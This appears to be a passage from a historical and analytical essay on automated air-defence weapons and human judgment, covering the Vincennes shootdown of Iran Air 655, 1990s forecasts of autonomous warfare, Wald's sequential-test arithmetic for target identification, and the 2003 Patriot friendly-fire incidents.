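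The main Aegis computer matched IFF replies to tracks separately, and it never recorded a Mode 2 reply from the airliner. But the petty officer announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and another operator put that label on the large screen. Several people believed that the ship's signals-intelligence room had also reported F-14s. The operator there denied it, so they may have heard the petty officer's report repeated and mistaken it for independent confirmation. One officer stood up and said that the track might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

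### The radio warnings

At 10:21 *Vincennes* reported an approaching F-14 to the admiral in Bahrain. Rogers intended to fire when it was 37 kilometres away unless it turned back. The admiral agreed, provided that the crew warned the aircraft first. The admiral had no working data link to check the track himself.

Cox counts seven warnings on the military distress frequency and three on the civilian one. The task force had told its ships that airliners would not answer on the military frequency. The civilian warnings probably had little chance of reaching the pilot either, because he was climbing away from the airport and talking to air traffic controllers on other channels. The ship had only one radio that could reach those channels, but the crew kept it on the distress frequency, and changing its preset frequencies could take an hour.

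Even a pilot who heard the warnings might not have known they were meant for him. The crew addressed an "unknown aircraft" or an "Iranian F-14" by its course, speed and position. They did not read out the aircraft's transponder code, which would have told the pilot whom they meant. The lack of a reply was therefore poor evidence of hostility, but Rogers counted it among his reasons for firing.

### The last two minutes

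Meanwhile the forward gun had jammed. The officer directing the surface fight turned the ship sharply at 30 knots so that the other gun could fire, and books and loose equipment fell off the consoles. When the aircraft was 37 kilometres away, Rogers held his fire, partly because the ship had not detected any radar signals from it.

The table compares some of the heights that the ship's computer recorded with those that members of the crew later remembered.

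| Iranian time | Distance | Recorded height | Remembered heights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:21 | 54 km | 2,100 m | 2,400 to 2,700 m |
| 10:22 | 46 km | 2,600 m | 3,700 m |
| 10:22 | 37 km | 3,000 m | 2,700 to 3,200 m |
| 10:23 | 28 km | 3,400 m | 2,300 to 3,400 m |
| 10:24 | 19 km | 3,900 m | 2,400 to 3,000 m |

The airliner never descended, but at about 10:23:40 the petty officer who coordinated the tracks began reporting that it was descending. Rogers's main adviser on the air battle, an officer sitting next to him, passed this on without looking at his own display, which would have shown the airliner climbing. Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05.

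The inexperienced officer who had to authorise the launch kept pressing the wrong buttons, and another operator requested a guidance radar from the system more than twenty times before he got one. The ship fired the missiles at 10:24:22, and they hit the airliner 21 seconds later, 15 kilometres away and at a height of 4,100 metres.

Fogarty's team could not fully explain the reports of a descent. Medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a man convinced he was watching an attack unconsciously made the data fit. More simply, he may have called out the distance, which was falling, and others took it for the height, or he may have confused the two himself. The large screens did not show height, and the small displays gave it as a number with no sign of whether it was rising or falling.

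It is also unclear how much the reports of a descent influenced the decision to fire. General George Crist, who had ordered the investigation, thought the last report might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, since Rogers had several other reasons to fire and the first report came only 20 to 30 seconds before his decision.

Crowe concluded that Rogers, who had shot down the airliner, had done what his country expected of him, and Rogers received a medal at the end of his tour. Brindel, the Stark's captain, had held his fire and lost his command. Any captain who compared the two outcomes would have had a strong incentive to shoot.

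### The track-number hypothesis

Rogers later offered a different explanation for the reports of a descent. *Vincennes* first numbered the airliner's track 4474, but another frigate, USS *Sides*, reported it over the data link as 4131. The Aegis computer matched the two tracks as one aircraft, adopted 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, without alerting the operators.

By coincidence, the crew of a destroyer outside the Gulf gave the track number 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. The British destroyer HMS *Manchester* then passed that track to *Vincennes* over the link. Rogers told Dotterway that he asked, "What is 4474 doing?" when the airliner was about 37 kilometres away. Someone typed in the number instead of selecting the airliner's symbol, and read out the data for the A-6, which was descending from 3,700 metres at 850 kilometres per hour.

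Cox presents this version as fact, and the ship's recordings support part of it. At 10:21 *Manchester* did transmit a track numbered 4474, a friendly aircraft about 200 kilometres away. During the next minute an operator on *Vincennes* selected it for five seconds. The aircraft was flying at 3,600 metres and 830 kilometres per hour. Two crew members later remembered almost exactly that speed for the airliner, which was flying at about 700. Someone who heard the A-6's height and then, a minute later, read the airliner's height of 3,400 metres could also have concluded that a single aircraft was descending, although both numbers were correct.

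Fogarty's team ruled out a mix-up on the ground that no second aircraft had carried the number 4131. That does not test Rogers's explanation, which depends on a second aircraft with the number 4474.

The timing is a bigger problem for the hypothesis. Track 4474 disappeared from the system 40 seconds after the operator selected it, at about the time the reports of a descent reached Rogers or earlier. It therefore cannot have supplied the low heights people remembered from the final seconds. At least one of those, 2,400 metres, matches the height of the falling wreckage half a minute after the missiles hit. Nobody recorded the internal voice circuit, so the evidence for the question about 4474 is Rogers's memory, and he had an obvious interest in the answer.

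Dotterway also made a weak statistical case for a second aircraft. She compared 18 remembered altitudes with the recorded ones, then excluded those that were close to the recordings and two that seemed out of place. The rest showed a strong downward trend, but they consisted of one high figure from 10:22 and a cluster of low ones from the last two minutes, so a line through them was bound to slope downwards.

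The reuse of the number is well established, and it may have started or strengthened the belief that the aircraft was descending. It cannot explain the original misidentification, because the crew were already calling the airliner an F-14 at 10:20, before the A-6 appeared in their system.

### Would more automation have saved the airliner?

Fogarty's team found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. This is the best argument for more automation that the incident provides. The computer had the correct height, speed and transponder code throughout, and much of the error arose as people selected, repeated and remembered the data. If someone had typed in the spoken reports of a descent, a simple program could have compared them with the recorded heights and flagged the contradiction.

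However, the equipment helped cause the errors. The IFF set kept monitoring the airport after the airliner had left, the computer changed the track number without alerting anyone, and the displays made it hard to see that the airliner was climbing.

The correct data also did not establish whose aircraft it was. A fighter can climb, follow an airline route and send a civilian code. Crowe pointed out that without the F-14 report the track would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and that an aircraft at that height and distance could still have attacked. A fully automatic system set to fire only at descending aircraft would not have shot down the airliner. If the system had been set to fire at any unidentified aircraft from Iran that ignored warnings and came within 37 kilometres, it would have destroyed the airliner more than a minute sooner, because Rogers chose to wait at that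 distance.

The false F-14 label made an attack seem likely, and it also lowered the probability of attack that seemed to justify firing. Suppose that a hit on the cruiser would have killed 37 people, as on *Stark*. If the aircraft is either an attacker or an airliner with 290 people aboard, the break-even probability for firing is 290 in 327, or 89%. If it is either an attacker or a harmless F-14 with a crew of two, the break-even probability falls to 2 in 39, or about 5%. Once the crew had stopped considering an airliner, even weak evidence of an attack could seem sufficient. Yet American ships had challenged seven Iranian F-14s in the previous three weeks, and none had attacked, so even a correct F-14 label would not have shown hostile intent.

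The captain of *Sides*, David Carlson, had much of the same information and decided that the aircraft was not a threat. It was climbing and sending out no radar signals, and he doubted that an F-14 could do much against a ship. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for *Sides*. According to Cox, Carlson kept his conclusion to himself because he assumed that the more advanced Aegis radar gave Rogers a better picture, so Rogers did not have another captain's judgment to check against his own.

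The aircraft was slow enough for a person to assess. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, several times what a crew might have against a low-flying missile, but he spent most of it on the gunboats. Cox reports that some other naval officers blamed Rogers's aggressiveness for putting him in that position. Staying out of Iranian waters would probably have given him more time to think than any faster computer could.

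### Research on decisions under stress

Fogarty and Crist both called for research on how stress affects the crews of modern warships. In 1990 the Navy began a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which ran for most of the decade.

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied how Aegis officers had made decisions in 14 real and simulated incidents. The officers seldom compared several courses of action. They usually recognised a familiar kind of situation and responded in the standard way. When the evidence was confusing, they tried to build a story that explained it. Their main difficulty was working out what was happening, so software that recommended an action would have helped with the easier part of the job.

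To improve teamwork, Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty trained teams of naval officers to notice when a colleague was overloaded and to pass on information before anyone asked for it. Some team leaders also learned to give short, regular summaries of the situation. In simulated battles, the trained teams did better than they had before the training and better than teams without it.

A group in San Diego built an experimental display that plotted each track's height and distance over time and listed the evidence for and against the track being a threat. With the new display, pairs of experienced officers in simulated air-defence scenarios asked fewer questions to clarify the situation, noticed more of the important tracks early and took more of the necessary defensive actions in time.

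These results are encouraging, but the officers knew they were in a simulator and that someone had planted difficult tracks for them to find. A plot of altitude over time would have shown *Vincennes*'s crew that the airliner was climbing. A list of evidence would have been less reliable, because it would probably have included the Mode 2 reply from Bandar Abbas as a strong reason to believe the aircraft was an F-14.

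## The argument that weapons will outrun human direction, 1993 to 2001

The Navy's research after the Iran Air disaster was based on the assumption that people would go on making these decisions and needed better help. Other writers of the 1990s thought people would soon be too slow to make them. One was Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for machines that read printed text aloud, who published his forecast in a column for *Library Journal*.

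Kurzweil (1993), in *May the Smartest Machine Win*, expected that several decades into the twenty-first century, missiles and pilotless aircraft would find their own targets. When such weapons met, they would attack and defend within seconds or even milliseconds, so the outcome would depend on which side had the better electronics and software, not on human reflexes. He also pointed out that a pilot's body limits how sharply an aircraft can turn.

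Kurzweil compared this with chess, at which by his count only a dozen or two people could still beat the fastest computers. The comparison leaves out identification. Both chess players can see every piece and its colour, whereas the crew of *Vincennes* did not know whose aircraft they were looking at. He did say war was harder than chess, because weapons would have to recognise patterns as well as calculate moves.

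He forecast that people would still have an important job, but they would do it before the battle. Engineers would study each weapon's weaknesses and design the next one, and specialist librarians would find the research the engineers needed.

### Three articles by Thomas K. Adams

Thomas K. Adams was a retired US Army lieutenant colonel with a doctorate in political science. His career of more than thirty years included counterguerrilla operations in Vietnam, drug missions in South America and peacekeeping in Bosnia. He wrote three articles on new technology for *Parameters* between 1998 and 2001. The last was the only one in which he described machines making the decisions.

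Adams (1998), in *Radical Destabilizing Effects of New Technologies*, warned that information technology has unplanned effects. His most dramatic example was the stock-market crash of October 1987, which he blamed on computer-driven trading. Many large investors were following programs that sold as prices fell, and the sales pushed prices down further, though economists disagree about how much of the crash this explains. He also thought it might soon be possible to monitor nearly all electronic transmissions, from radio to mobile phones, though nobody could yet process the resulting "oceans of data". In a footnote he described spoofing, which means giving an enemy's sensors a complete and consistent but entirely false picture.

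In *The Real Military Revolution*, Adams (2000) turned to the infantry. The Army was testing Land Warrior, a kit that gave each soldier a computer, two radios and a small screen in front of one eye. Adams imagined a city battle in which a single squad ran its own flying and crawling robots. Even the commanders of small units would receive more data than they could use, and soldiers would have no time to send requests up the chain of command and wait for answers. He concluded that squads and individual soldiers would have to decide for themselves.

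He compared such an army to a flock of birds. Simulated birds will fly as a flock, with nobody directing them, if each follows three rules: keep clear of the others, match the speed and direction of those nearby, and head for the middle of the group. In his version, leaders would set clear goals and otherwise guide the force as a shepherd drives a herd, by pushing at a few important points. He admitted that such a force would be hard to control, predict or understand.

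The article that people remember is Adams (2001), *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*. It began with what the defence writer Robert Bunker called "human space", the part of a battle that people can see, hear and feel. For most of history all fighting took place there. Radar let crews fire at enemies they saw only as green marks on a screen. Cruise missiles could fly missions that had once needed a pilot, and the Phalanx gun could search for a target, track it, shoot it and check that it was destroyed. Adams expected the next munitions to find and attack targets by themselves on the ground, in the air and in space.

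These examples differ in how much control people give up. A radar operator still decides whether to fire, and someone chooses a cruise missile's target before launch. Of the weapons already in service on his list, only Phalanx selects what to shoot at, and it does so in the last few seconds of an attack on its own ship.

Adams thought the change was close. In 2000 a US Senate committee added $246.3 million to a defence bill to speed up work on unmanned weapons. It wanted a third of deep-strike aircraft to be uncrewed within ten years and a third of ground combat vehicles within fifteen. The armed forces missed both targets by a wide margin.

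In December 2001 President Bush praised the Predator drone's work in Afghanistan and predicted that the military would rely more on unmanned vehicles. Paul Mann's *Aviation Week* article *Bush Sees Long Future for Autonomous Weapons* (2001) discussed the speech alongside Adams's forecast. In Mann's summary, Adams predicted that weapons would become so fast, small and numerous that the battle would be too complex for people to direct. The weapons would search for targets, analyse them, help decide whether to attack, choose and release the munitions, and report the results. The difference between a machine that helps to decide and one that decides alone "is a matter of programming".

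That is correct in a narrow sense, because the crew of an Aegis ship can switch between the two arrangements by changing a setting. But a program that fires at the right targets is much harder to write than one that only fires.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff maintained that technology could equip soldiers but not replace them. Adams answered that computers had not come near their theoretical limits, and that a future computer the size of a grain of salt might have the power of a hundred personal computers. This is a good answer to doubts about computer speed, but more computing power would not remove the limits on what a radar echo can reveal about an aircraft.

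The article is mainly a forecast, which does not mean Adams wanted what he predicted. He wrote that future generations might consider tactical warfare "properly the business of machines and not appropriate for people at all". Rebecca Grant quoted the line thirteen years later in *The Autonomy Question*, an article for Air & Space Forces Magazine. Because the line is limited to "tactical" warfare, it leaves people the decisions above the level of the single fight, such as whether to go to war and what for, but not the decision that Rogers faced on *Vincennes*.

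Anyone who wants to turn the forecast into a recommendation has to add that the machines would decide well enough.

### The argument in four premises

Neither Kurzweil nor Adams numbered his reasons, but together they come to roughly this:

1. Engagements will be over before a person can react.
2. There will be more weapons and targets than people can attend to.
3. Sensors will produce more data than people can understand.
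4. A side that waits for people to decide will lose to a side that does not.

So armies will let machines decide.

The claims about numbers and data are not enough to support this conclusion. In 2000 Adams accepted both claims but concluded that soldiers on the spot should decide, since each would face only a small part of the battle. To conclude that machines should decide instead, he needed the further claim that even people on the spot are too slow.

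### How long it takes to be sure

Kurzweil's milliseconds apply to two weapons dodging and jamming each other at close range. Somebody usually launched those weapons minutes earlier. A ship under attack by a low-flying missile can have only a few seconds to respond, as in the earlier 8-second example. Nobody can deliberate in that time, but Rogers had more than three and a half minutes.

Faster weapons can even give the defender more time. In the earlier example, the ship's interceptor took 11 seconds to reach its target. Several armed forces now use lasers against drones. A laser beam reaches its target at once, but it needs a few seconds to burn through and has a much shorter range.

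Computers almost eliminate the time a defender needs to act. They can do much less to shorten the time needed to gather evidence, because the radar has to scan the target again or the target has to do something revealing.

Abraham Wald, a statistician who worked on military problems at Columbia University during the Second World War, devised a way to calculate how many observations are needed. After each radar look, the computer works out how much more likely an attacker would be to produce that echo than a friendly aircraft would. It adds the natural logarithm of this ratio to a running total, which rises when the echo is more typical of an attacker and falls when it is more typical of a friendly aircraft. If the commander will accept an error rate of *e* both for firing on friendly aircraft and for clearing attackers, the system fires when the total reaches ln((1 − *e*)/*e*), clears the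 aircraft when it falls to minus that amount, and looks again while it is in between.

When the target is an attacker, the total ends at the upper limit with probability 1 − *e* and at the lower one with probability *e*. Its average final value is therefore (1 − 2*e*) times the limit. If each look moves the total by an average of *D* in the right direction, the expected number of looks is about

(1 − 2*e*) × ln((1 − *e*)/*e*) / *D*

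By symmetry, the result is the same for a friendly aircraft if its echoes are equally informative. The formula gives a slightly low result because the last look usually takes the total past the limit.

Suppose that *D* is 0.5, as it would be in the earlier example of hostility scores if friendly aircraft averaged 0 and attackers averaged 1 instead of 3. The table is based on one look every four seconds.

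| Error rate | Average looks | Average time | Friends fired at, out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 | 14 seconds | 400 |
| 1% | 9.0 | 36 seconds | 40 |
| 0.1% | 13.8 | 55 seconds | 4 |
| 0.01% | 18.4 | 74 seconds | 0.4 |

The processor's speed does not appear in the formula. A better program would not help either, because Wald and his colleague Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other rule with the same error rates needs fewer looks on average. Waiting longer does help. In the table, each extra 18 seconds or so cuts the errors to a tenth.

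Wald's method averages nine looks because it settles the obvious cases quickly and spends much longer on the doubtful ones. A ship often can't wait that long, so the averages are too optimistic. The ship in the earlier example had 48 seconds against the slower missile, enough for twelve looks. If it must decide by then, the lowest error rate that a person or a computer can achieve in both directions is about 4%. With 8 seconds, enough for two looks, the lowest rate is about 24%.

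These figures depend heavily on *D*, though. Few things other than missiles skim the waves at 900 metres per second. If *D* were 4.5, the value for scores that average 0 and 3, the lowest possible error rate after two looks would fall from 24% to about 2%. Very fast targets are often distinctive, so a machine can have good evidence when a person has no time. Each look at an aircraft that might be either a fighter or an airliner provides much less evidence, but such an aircraft is usually slower, which leaves time for more looks.

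### Ten silences from a dead transponder

Wald's calculation assumes that the looks are independent, meaning that an error in one does not make an error in the next more likely. A fault that affects every look violates this assumption.

Suppose that an identification friend or foe (IFF) system is used where one friendly aircraft in 100 has a dead transponder, a working transponder fails to answer one interrogation in ten at random, and attackers never answer. The system interrogates an aircraft ten times and gets no reply. If its program is written on the assumption that every friendly aircraft has a working transponder, the chance of a friendly aircraft missing all ten is one in ten billion. Even with 4,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy, the program would calculate odds of 2.5 million to one that the aircraft is hostile.

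About 40 of those 4,000 friendly aircraft have dead transponders and would not answer either. The real odds are therefore 40 to one that the aircraft is friendly, even after a thousand more questions.

A careful programmer would allow for dead transponders, given a reasonable estimate of how often they fail, but would find it harder to allow for a fault that nobody has thought of. The only remedy is evidence that the fault does not affect, such as the pattern that engine blades leave in the radar echo or a report from someone who can see the aircraft.

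### Too many objects and too much data

The number of missiles in a saturation attack is a strong reason to delegate to a computer. An operator who needs 20 seconds to judge a track and has 48 seconds can judge only two. Thirty missiles arriving together would need fifteen operators, each sure of which tracks were theirs, while one computer could process all thirty.

The argument is much weaker on an ordinary day, because the right response to nearly every object in the sky is to leave it alone. A computer can set aside the tracks that are easy to recognise and show a person the few that are not. This fails only if too many doubtful tracks appear at once. A person can also approve fire against a whole group of missiles with one decision, which saves time but means firing on any friendly aircraft that the system has wrongly put in the group.

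Adams took a good explanation of why data grow faster than anyone's ability to use them from the military historian Martin van Creveld. Armies want certainty, so they create specialists to provide it. The specialists need information of their own, which creates more organisations and more demand for information. On this account, a computer that processes data faster may simply encourage everyone to collect more.

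The crew of *Vincennes* had plenty of data but needed a clearer display of the airliner's altitude, which a computer could have given them without taking over the decision. Too much data is therefore a reason to let machines sort and summarise it, but not a reason to let them fire, unless people cannot use the summary in time.

A serious reply is that people who depend on a machine's summary may have little real control. An article in War Room (2026), the Army War College's online journal, predicts that people in machine-speed systems will bundle decisions, defer too much to the computer's advice or change its settings without permission. The result would be at best "an illusion of human control". That is close to what Adams meant when he wrote of weapons working without meaningful human intervention. This reply shows that human approval of each shot may be worth little, but it gives no reason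 to think the machine's summary is right.

Adams's footnote on spoofing describes one way an automatic weapon could be wrong. If an enemy has supplied false but consistent data, faster processing will only confirm the false picture sooner. The officers who dismissed the missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 could check them against sensors outside the faulty system. An automatic weapon would need a similar outside source and a way to determine when to prefer it.

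### Would the slower side lose?

A ship that waits too long in a duel with a missile gets hit. Kurzweil applied the same reasoning to whole wars and cited the Gulf War of 1991 as evidence. He wrote that the coalition's computers had total control of the battlefield and that the Pentagon's engineers had won the war.

In the same war, however, the coalition kept Patriot under orders not to fire at aircraft, which gave up nearly all the speed its automation offered, and still won easily. It could do without that speed because its fighters controlled the sky. The same orders would have done much more harm to a force under constant air attack. So whether slowness loses a war depends on who is attacking and how often, and on how many friendly aircraft a faster system would shoot down.

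Adams himself had given another reason for doubt in 1998. He recalled that in 1945 the American military was about a decade ahead of any other, but that within five years a much weaker enemy had fought it to a standstill in Korea.

Daniel Davis, an Army officer who worked on the service's programme for robotic vehicles, pointed out in Armed Forces Journal's *Who decides* (2007) that countries copy each other's weapons. The British Army saw Hiram Maxim's machine gun in 1885, and within five years half a dozen other European countries had adopted it. By 1914 it gave neither side an advantage. If the same happens with automatic weapons, each side may delegate decisions to them because it fears the other will, and both may end up with weapons that nobody has time to check. That would fulfil Adams's forecast without making either side better off.

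Unmanned weapons can also make it safer to wait, so a robot can hold fire where a frightened soldier could not. Davis interviewed Lee Fetterman, a colonel who had used a small robot called PackBot in Afghanistan to look inside buildings. Soldiers clearing a building under fire might throw in a grenade before entering. When the robot's camera showed women and children, Fetterman's men did not throw one. If only a robot is in danger, a missed threat kills nobody, and the break-even probability for firing in the earlier formula rises to 100%.

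That advantage disappears when the machine is protecting people, as an air-defence battery nearly always is. But many of the unmanned vehicles Adams had in mind were for attack, and these have one less reason to hurry because they carry no crew.

### What machines do better

The best reply to the evidence problem is that computers can combine more kinds of evidence in the same few seconds. If two independent sensors each have a *D* of 0.5, their combined *D* is 1, and the time needed for a 1% error rate falls from 36 seconds to 18. A crew passing reports by voice could not combine the evidence nearly as quickly. The gain depends on the sensors being independent and the computer matching their tracks correctly. If the computer has joined an airliner's track to another aircraft's, it will use evidence about that aircraft to identify the airliner.

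Machines also do not panic. Grant's article quotes a team at California Polytechnic State University, working for the Office of Naval Research, who suggested that robots would be free of the emotion, adrenaline and stress that make soldiers overreact. The *Vincennes* incident supports this, since the ship's computer recorded the airliner climbing while men under fire reported that it was descending.

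However, the people who write a machine's rules can build their fear into those rules. The Navy labeled tracks from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and a computer, though it feels no fear, would have applied that label to every airliner that left Bandar Abbas.

Fetterman thought robots should find targets, deliver weapons and assess the damage, but never decide to kill. He regarded that decision as a moral duty of soldiers. He gave Davis an example from Iraq, where his men had shot two gunmen coming out of a walled courtyard and were about to storm it. He told them to wait, went in with an interpreter and found a woman, a toddler and a baby.

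Fetterman credited his instincts and said he had no evidence, but he had heard women and children wailing behind the wall. He noticed evidence that the standard drill did not account for and changed the plan. That is a valuable ability, and a program limited to the drill would have lacked it. But this is one success, told by the man himself, and he had a moment to stop and listen. The people who mistakenly identified an attacking F-14 over the Gulf were also trusting their sense of the situation.

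If a missile will hit in five seconds, there is no such moment, and the only alternative to an automatic gun is no defence at all. The gun may make mistakes, but the crew can limit them by switching it on only when no friends are likely to be near. Neither Fetterman's courtyard nor the airliner counts against using Phalanx this way.

### Too complex for the programmers as well?

Adams treated complexity as a reason to hand control to a program. Complexity may also be a reason to doubt the program, since people write it before the battle.

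"Too complex for humans to direct" can mean that there are too many objects to handle or that a single one is hard to identify, and automation is an obvious help only with the first problem. A hundred identical missiles are too much for a crew, but they all pose the same problem, so engineers can solve it once and test the solution on a range. A damaged friendly jet that returns by the wrong route with a silent transponder, during a real attack, is hard to identify because several unusual things have happened together, and the programmers may never have considered that combination.

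*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a similar objection to weapons that use modern AI. It argues that autonomy is most useful in conditions such as lost communications and the need for speed, where current AI models are most fragile and nobody is available to step in. The group wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, so it has reason to stress the dangers. The objection is strongest where the conditions of battle differ from those the designers tested, and weaker against a gun that has shot down hundreds of realistic targets in trials.

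Even simple programs can behave unexpectedly when many of them interact. The three rules for simulated birds contain no instruction to form a flock, and the trading programs of 1987 had no instruction to cause a crash. Two automatic defences that respond to each other's movements could also produce a result that neither was programmed to produce, even if each followed its rules correctly, and testing either one alone would not reveal this.

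Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions*, an article from a research centre at West Point, argues that real-time human oversight cannot reliably make up for a badly built system, and that the most important human judgments come earlier, when people set the system's limits and decide which errors to tolerate. Kurzweil, who put his engineers and librarians on the front line, would probably have agreed. But those early judgments require some understanding of what the system will do, and Adams had listed "nonunderstandable" among the disadvantages of his swarms. "Whether we understand a system or not, we are responsible for it," he wrote, "so understanding would help."

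## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Less than two years after Adams's article appeared, the US Army invaded Iraq with the Patriot, a weapon that could already operate much as he had described. Patriot crews fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and probably hit them all. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery.

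### How Patriot got its automatic mode

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a van where two soldiers sit at screens. The officer on the right directs the battle, and the assistant on the left selects tracks to examine. Several batteries report to a battalion command post, which combines their tracks and connects the batteries to the rest of the air defence.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot was only slightly more automated than Hawk, the missile system that preceded it, but its automatic mode was very different. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the automatic logic was adapted from Safeguard, the nuclear-armed missile defence of the 1970s.

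Safeguard's computer was supposed to fight the opening minutes of a nuclear war at the edge of space. It had few friendly objects to hit there, and a mistake would have mattered little compared with the rest of the war. Patriot covers the lower sky, where fighters, airliners and missiles fly together and are much easier to confuse. Once its automatic mode was on, the crew also had few ways to influence the computer's choices short of stopping an engagement.

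Hawley worked on studies of Patriot before the Army put it into service in 1984. Some people in the Army wanted crews to use Patriot in automatic mode by default. His team's results suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, because the software could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous tracks. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use the mode, but kept it in the system because it already existed and might be useful in a very large Soviet attack.

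The 1991 Gulf War changed the Army's mind about automatic mode. By then Patriot could engage short-range ballistic missiles such as the Scuds Iraq was firing. Crews had too little time to engage them manually, so they switched to automatic. How many they hit is disputed. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* describes that version of Patriot as having had little success against Scuds. The Army nevertheless came out of the war confident in the system, and automatic mode became normal.

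Reports in 1991 also described near misses in which Patriot misclassified friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on automatic mode, but he persuaded nobody. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to the soldiers who use it, adds that a series of later tests showed the same classification errors. The developers did not fully correct the errors, and the instructors did not teach crews about them.

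In 2003 Patriot was again not assigned to shoot down aircraft. According to the Defense Science Board, its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home on a radar's transmissions. These limits protected friendly aircraft only as long as the crew knew they were aircraft, and in both shootdowns Patriot had classified the aircraft as a missile.

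### Missiles that were not there

The crews had plenty of warning that their screens could be wrong. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, travelled with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait before and during the invasion. His *Blue On Blue* (2004) describes soldiers watching what their screens showed as an incoming ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18.

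More often, the system showed a missile when nothing was there. Riggs reports hundreds of these false tracks, which the Army called "spurious". The battalion's commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon's representative. The company's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, so the crews could not practise telling them from real ones. When a neighbouring battery shot down the first Iraqi missile of the war, a soldier in the van wondered at first whether the missile was real.

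A battery in Jordan had seen false tracks too, but nobody told the units in Kuwait. Douglas (2003), in *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, an information paper from the Army's air-defence school, confirms that Patriot units in different countries did not share information about such anomalies. Riggs found that the pilots had not heard about them either.

### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They checked the track with their IFF equipment and got no reply. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, so they fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at a height of about 5,500 metres, killing both men aboard.

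The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because its programmers had based them on the many types available around the world. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been limited to the weapons Iraq was known to have.

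The computer had classified the Tornado as a missile partly because it received no IFF reply. A crew that checked the IFF again therefore learned almost nothing new, though the result may have felt like a second piece of evidence.

The Tornado's IFF transponder was probably broken. The ground crew had tested it before take-off, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it responded to any interrogation during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that did not trigger a cockpit warning, so the crew would not have known to follow the procedure for returning without IFF.

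The battery had few other ways to identify the track. It had not received the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used, although a transponder without power would not have answered a Mode 1 query either. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it reached its battalion by radio through a neighbouring battery. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis on the accident, points out that the crew therefore depended on a single source of identification, Mode 4, which failed.

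The crew had about one minute according to the Ministry of Defence, but less than ten seconds according to Hawley's 2007 report. They may be counting from different moments. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's flight path changed. With a minute, the crew could have waited a little, but the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

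Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The Ministry of Defence, however, writes that the crew decided to engage the Tornado and launched the missile. If so, a person approved the shot, but this added no protection because he had the same wrong label as the computer and, like it, no transponder signal. More automation would not have saved the Tornado either, because a faster system would have fired at the same track earlier, with less chance for the track to be reclassified.

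### The F-16

The next day, about 50 kilometres south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The F-16's pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the battery. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, AP reported. The Defense Science Board says the battery was mistaken for an enemy one.

A person decided to fire this time, but a Patriot battery had helped cause the shooting by locking on to a friendly aircraft. Pilots had become afraid of the batteries. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes the air-war historian Lambeth, who wrote that several crews had to drop chaff (strips that confuse radar), turn hard and call a radar aircraft to make a Patriot battery break its lock.

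The F-16 had fired an anti-radiation missile, the kind of weapon that the other battery mistook the Tornado for the night before. The result gives some idea of what that battery risked by waiting. Such a missile aims at the radar, and this one killed no one, whereas the shot at the Tornado killed two. One lucky case proves little, and losing a battery's radar leaves the troops around it exposed to ballistic missiles. Still, the threat to the battery did not clearly justify firing at a doubtful target.

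### Why "ready" meant "fire"

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before Patriot fired at anything. They left the system in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so the computer could still choose a target but could not fire at it.

Nathan White, a 30-year-old Navy lieutenant, flew F/A-18s from the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. In his last e-mail home, he listed avoiding Patriot missiles among his main worries, according to UPI (2003). Just after midnight on 2 April, he and another pilot were returning from a bombing mission when they passed near Karbala, where intelligence officers had told Patriot crews to expect missiles with chemical warheads.

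According to CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, an American radar aircraft was tracking both jets and had reported them as friendly. Patriot was also tracking them but labelled them unknown, and it did not connect its tracks with those from the radar aircraft.

Then a Patriot battery reported a ballistic missile. The battalion's command post accepted the report, and seconds later a second battery nearer the front reported a missile heading for its own position. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes a summary by US Central Command, which ran the war, saying that the three crews grew "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". Their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because both batteries had the same type of radar and the same software. A fault that caused a false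 report from one could easily cause a false report from the other.

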